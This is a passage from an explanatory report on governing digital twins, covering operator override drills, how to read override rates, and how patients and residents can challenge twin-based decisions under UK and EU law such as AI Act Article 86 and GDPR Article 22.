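| SCOPE-DT | 0.66% | 96.35% | 0.93% |

SCOPE-DT unsafely executed between 0.66% and 0.94% of proposals, depending on the field. In manufacturing, it contained failures no better than full re-evaluation, since the difference of 0.01 percentage points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It also completed slightly less of the unaffected work.

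Roy's method appears to be better at restoring authority, but the evidence is weak. A program generated the incidents, the correct answers and the restoration times, and it used a different recovery model for each method. The gap between 0.93% and 5.22% therefore depends on how Roy set up those models, and it doesn't show how often a real control room would restore a twin too early. The evaluation involved no human operators, though Roy plans to study them later. The list of obligations is useful even without the software, because a company could print it and keep it beside the restore button.

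### An industry position

Roy's design keeps the software that proposes an action separate from the software that authorises it. Some people in the industry want this to be a general rule. In February 2026 the Digital Twin Consortium, a trade group with over 200 members, published an "Industrial AI Agent Manifesto" with ten laws for AI agents that work with physical systems. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley summarise the manifesto in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*. They call immediate human override, safe shutdown and "graceful degradation to simpler control modes" non-negotiable, and warn that abruptly halting an agent can leave equipment in an unsafe state. Another law requires more structured safety as autonomy increases.

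These are sensible principles, and the warning about abrupt halts fits the pump example well. But the summary gives no time limits, tests or pass marks for an override, so a supplier could claim to comply with a button that nobody has timed. It also argues that digital twins solve the problem of governing agents, and its lead author works for XMPro, which sells such software. It says that digital twins already do this work in hospitals, factories and power plants, but gives no results from them. The authors add that their opinions are not necessarily the Consortium's.

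### Override drills

The times in a time test are guesses until somebody measures them. According to the paper *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a disproportionate share of accidents in the process industries happened when the required actions went wrong or came too late. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls for timed demonstrations of manual actions for fires at nuclear plants, with staff carrying them out as far as possible.

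A water company could run such drills on a simulator connected to a copy of the twin. The 737 MAX tests suggest that the drills should include the distractions of a real failure. The frozen sensor should set off the same secondary alarms it would in reality, while the telephone rings and another pump needs attention. Some drills should come unannounced in the middle of a night shift, because an operator who expects an emergency will detect it much sooner. The team should time each of the five steps separately, since a slow alarm and a confusing screen need different fixes.

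A simulator can't show whether the real pump restarts in 120 seconds, so the company also has to test the equipment itself, at a time when low pressure would do no harm. The same test should check the automatic fallback and the emergency stop. Each drill should end with the operator handing control back to the twin, which is easy to forget because the emergency seems to be over.

If operators beat the limit in all 20 drills, their true success rate could still be as low as 86%, by the same calculation as for the audit-trail tests. The company should therefore keep the automatic fallback even if its operators have never failed a drill.

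### What override rates can show

Companies can easily count how often operators override a twin, but the number is hard to interpret. A rate of 2% may mean that the twin is nearly always right or that operators approve its recommendations without checking them.

In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, careful operators rejected 6.1% of recommendations, and about 5.1% after the twin became far more accurate. Hurried operators rejected only 1.6%, even though the twin had not improved. A manager who saw the rate fall from 6.1% to 1.6% might think the twin had improved, when the operators had stopped checking carefully.

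The rate also leaves out the most important cases, the bad recommendations that operators approved. The automatic fallback can reveal some of them. If it restarts a pump after an operator approved the stop, either the operator missed an error or the fallback reacted unnecessarily, and an engineer can usually tell which from the pressure record. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long a fallback stays in control, how large a change it makes and how close to the limit it acts. Months without activations may mean that the twin is working well or that the fallback is broken, which is another reason to test the fallback regularly.

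Override rates are most useful for finding changes to investigate. If one shift rejects 8% of pump stops and another rejects 1%, the company should compare their workloads and the districts they supervise before deciding either is wrong. If rejections suddenly double in one district, a sensor there may be failing. Setting a target for the rate would make it unreliable as a warning sign, because operators could meet the target by rejecting harmless recommendations or approving doubtful ones.

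## How can people affected by a decision challenge it?

To challenge a decision based on a digital twin, people need to know that somebody used a twin, what assumptions it contained about them, who made the decision and where to appeal. European law gives some of them a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover most decisions about water networks, flood defences and medical treatment. Everyone else has to rely on a doctor's duty to inform them, on public access to information, or on a regulator.

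A record that satisfies an engineer may not help the people affected by a decision. For a digital twin of a patient's heart, an engineer can repeat the calculation using the entry "ECG completeness 64%, gaps filled by method B, model 3.1". The patient needs to read something like "you wore the heart monitor on nine days out of 14, and the software estimated the other five from other patients' readings". He may be the only person who knows that he took the monitor off because he felt ill. The decision record described earlier also has no field to show where he can complain.

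### A twin of a patient's heart

*Realising the digital twin* (Burr, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible twin for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It would simulate blood flow through a model of the patient's heart and use machine learning to predict when the rhythm will fail. A cardiologist could then try treatments on the model, such as drugs or ablation, which destroys the tissue that sends the faulty signals.

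Suppose a digital twin of a patient's heart estimates a 44% chance that ablation will keep the heart in normal rhythm for a year. The hospital normally offers ablation only when that chance is above 50%, so the cardiologist recommends drugs.

She still has a duty to inform him. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery* (2015) that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and about reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch* (2023), it held that doctors may leave out an alternative they don't consider reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion would support them. If the cardiologist concludes from the 44% figure that ablation is unreasonable, the patient may never hear about it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* points out that patients' rights in the EU come mainly from national law.

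*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) suggests that a useful explanation could cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its relevant limitations, and the alternatives. More technical detail probably wouldn't help, because it can overload patients until they defer to the doctor. Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether the patient can answer these questions after the appointment. This test is demanding, because between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information.

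### What "the clinician decides" leaves out

If the patient complains, the hospital may reply that the cardiologist made the decision. Formally she did, but she may have seen only a score, and wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier. Burr and colleagues cite a warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

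As Ankolekar notes, European data protection law gives its strongest rights to people affected by fully automated decisions. Having a doctor review and sign off on a decision is meant to protect patients, but it may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

The hospital could make the cardiologist's role clearer by having her record her own view before she sees the forecast. If she favoured ablation until she saw the twin's forecast of 44%, the patient knows that the forecast changed the decision and that its assumptions are worth disputing.

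The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a patient to get a copy of his personal data and have errors corrected, whoever made the decision. That covers the monitor's readings and probably the forecast. It doesn't normally cover the model, which another cardiologist might need to give a proper second opinion.

### The research on medical twins

Burr and colleagues reviewed the literature on the ethical, legal and social problems of medical digital twins. They found 106 papers in three databases, kept 23 after reading titles and abstracts, and added six through a citation search. Three reviewers independently labelled the issues in these 29 papers and merged their 182 labels into 34. The team used a weighted score to select 11 major themes, including privacy, unequal access and bias.

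Transparency, patients' autonomy and liability scored as minor themes in the review, although a patient challenging a decision would care about all three. The scores reflect how much researchers write about a subject, not how much harm it causes. The reviewers acknowledge that their search favoured technical papers over legal ones and missed work on medical AI that doesn't use the term "digital twin".

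They nevertheless consider liability a fundamental gap, and call current malpractice rules "entirely inadequate" for decisions based on twins. That seems too strong, given the UK legal statement's conclusion that an NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, is more careful: she uses "accountability vacuum" for unclear or neglected responsibilities in clinical AI, and says she doesn't mean an absence of law.

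In their review, Burr and colleagues found little proof that twins of organs improve treatment. The large savings that some papers report come from twins of hospital operations. So the patient can reasonably ask how often the twin's forecasts have been right for people like him, though the hospital may not know. The reviewers recommend standard wording for telling patients how well a model has been validated and how uncertain it is, and guidelines on who is accountable when a clinician overrides a twin.

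### A flood twin that chooses between districts

A city's decisions can affect thousands of people at once, none of whom can opt out. In an invented example, a city can afford one flood barrier, and its twin compares two districts:

| | Riverside | Millfield |
|---|---|---|
| Registered homes at risk | 300 | 800 |
| Average value | €500,000 | €150,000 |
| Damage in a severe flood, at 20% of value | €30 million | €24 million |

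The twin recommends protecting Riverside because its designers set it to minimise damage in euros. If they had set it to protect as many households as possible, it would have recommended Millfield. The flood forecast is the same either way, and no hydraulic test can settle which goal is right. The council therefore owes both districts public reasons, which any resident can examine and dispute. It should explain that it chose to minimise the cost of damage, a choice voters can reject, rather than say only that the model recommended Riverside.

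Some people may also be missing from the data. Suppose the city counts homes from its property register, and landlords in Millfield rent out 250 unregistered basement flats. If a flood does €30,000 of damage to each, Millfield's total rises to €31.5 million, and it should get the barrier even by the city's own measure. The tenants know about the flats but may not know that the city left them out of its calculation.

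In *Beyond Compliance*, Ben Daya, Audy and Ben Daya (2026) warn that a system can perform well on average while repeatedly disadvantaging the same groups, and can offer appeals that people lack the time, skills or money to use. A three-week online consultation in technical English, for example, would be of little use to many of the basement tenants. *Beyond Compliance* proposes a framework for continually checking a twin's assumptions, looking for hidden harm and letting affected groups change the twin's goals. The framework draws on 78 sources, 45 of which the researchers selected by hand, and they have yet to test it in practice.

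As a simpler first step, a city could publish the twin's goal, its main assumptions and the changes that would reverse its recommendation, all before the council votes. In this example, one such change would be finding more than 200 uncounted flats in Millfield. Residents could then look for those flats instead of disputing the whole model.

If the city refuses, residents in the EU and the UK can request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason. The legal definition expressly includes economic analyses and assumptions behind measures that affect the environment, so it should cover the 20% damage figure. Residents can also ask a court to review the decision, but it will mainly check whether the council acted lawfully, not whether it chose the better district.

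### The UK's ethical framework

The UK's National Digital Twin Programme, which the Treasury launched in 2018, develops standards and tools for a market in twins. Its aims include making them "trustworthy" and "ethical", according to the UK government's *National Digital Twin Programme (NDTP)* page. Loughborough University, whose academics helped to write the programme's ethical framework, lists its five principles:

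- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

A Millfield resident could cite at least three of these principles against the council. But the university's announcement mentions no procedure for objecting to a decision, though it says that further work will develop the guidelines. The eight contributors it names come from universities, two national laboratories and the Open Data Institute, and none represents a residents' group.

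Earlier research for the programme recommended a process for involving civil society, according to Construction Management's *How to ensure that the national digital twin is ethical*. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* likewise advises public bodies to engage affected communities when they weigh ethical trade-offs. Both would help reveal the basement flats if the council consulted before it chose the site.

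### The right to an explanation in EU law

The AI Act's right to an explanation is in Article 86. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system has to provide them, and the person doesn't need to go to court. The right applies if:

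- the organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III
- the system isn't on the list because of its use in critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already provides the same right

The second condition excludes the pump twin from Article 86, even if it is dangerous enough to count as high-risk. It also excludes the flood twin. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of high-risk infrastructure systems, such as one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. If the flood twin resembles these, the exception applies; otherwise, it probably isn't on the list.

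Most medical twins fall outside Article 86 for a different reason. Those that are high-risk are usually classified that way because they are medical devices, but Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Ankolekar writes as though it covered both. In health care, the list includes emergency triage, according to *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025). According to the European Commission, it would also include a twin that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for cancer screening, but not one that only identifies people who might need preventive care.

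It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The article is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules that the EU postponed, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the definition of "high-risk", which is among the postponed rules.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, they can normally demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The limits are stricter for decisions based on health data, which usually require explicit consent or a specific law.

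Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation, because the clearest mention of one is in a recital, which isn't binding (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract because an algorithm rated her a poor credit risk. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, the court confirmed a genuine right to an explanation, detailed enough for the person to use their other rights.

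"Solely automated" decisions can also include ones that involve a person. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in what a lender does, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) explains. By the same reasoning, a hospital that never offers ablation below 50% may be making automated decisions, even if a cardiologist signs each one.

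| Decision | Article 86 | GDPR rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An operator stops a pump on the twin's advice | No | No |
| A council chooses a barrier site with the flood twin | No | No |
| A cardiologist weighs the heart twin's forecast against other evidence | No | No |
| A hospital always follows the heart twin's forecast | No | Probably |
| A nurse checks a twin's ranking of emergency patients | Yes | Usually not |
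| Software alone decides who is eligible for screening | Only if the GDPR gives no equivalent right | Yes |

The first three rows probably describe most of the important decisions that organisations make with twins today. A twin based purely on physics may also fall outside Article 86 because it isn't an AI system, though the GDPR applies to any kind of software. Quebec's health information law has a similar gap. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, it entitles patients to the reasons for a decision and a chance to put their case to someone who can review it, but only if the decision was exclusively automated.

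### When the supplier has the evidence

A right to an explanation is of little use if the organisation that owes the explanation can't give one. The hospital has the heart patient's readings and the cardiologist's notes. The supplier knows how "method B" fills gaps and how well the model did in tests, and a cloud company may hold the log of the calculation. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped a particular result.

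*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding "explanation cards" to the documents that the AI Act already requires from suppliers. A hospital could use these cards to prepare explanations for patients. The cards would help answer general questions, such as how the software treats missing days, but they can't show what difference the five missing days made to this patient. Somebody has to run the twin again to find that out.

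### Three ways to get at the evidence

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access under a contract | Quick answers and a rerun with corrected data | The hospital or city must have negotiated it in advance |
| Independent investigator | Findings from somebody who has seen the confidential evidence | May be slow, or decline to investigate |
| Protected disclosure | The affected person's own expert can test the model | Experts cost money |

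For a single patient, the best route is probably through the hospital's contract with its supplier. The contract could require the supplier to identify the model version and the estimated data within ten working days, and to repeat the calculation with corrections. Suppose the patient's watch recorded his heart rhythm on the five missing days, and the forecast for ablation rises from 44% to 56% when the supplier adds those readings. The forecast is now above the hospital's threshold, which gives him good grounds for a new assessment, although it doesn't prove that ablation is the better treatment. The supplier can provide all this without disclosing its code. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation.

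The patient isn't a party to the contract between the hospital and the supplier, so he normally can't enforce it. English law allows a contract to give outsiders that right, and the hospital could ask for such a clause, though few suppliers are likely to welcome it.

After an outage that affects a whole district, an independent investigator makes more sense, because the water company and its supplier both have a stake in the findings. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. This includes those left out by Article 86, such as the residents and the laundry in the pump example. The authority can order corrections, call on independent technical advisers, and act against a high-risk system that is dangerous even if it complies with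 the Act.

But the authority only has to take a complaint into account, and it can't award compensation. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* argues that the Act largely sidelines patients, who can do little until a system has harmed them. BEUC wants people to be able to ask for an explanation and then use it to support a complaint. An organisation that refused to explain would have to give its reasons within a short deadline. The residents in the pump example would have to complain without an explanation of what the twin had done.

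Protected disclosure is for disputes where affected people need to test the evidence themselves. Courts can already order it in product liability cases. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, a company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites official guidance that companies can't use trade secrets as an excuse to refuse all information.

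A city could apply the same idea to its flood twin. It would publish the goal, the assumptions and the results for each district, and let an expert chosen by the residents examine the full model under a confidentiality agreement. It could keep the control codes for its floodgates secret because an attacker could use them, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of homes it counted in Millfield.
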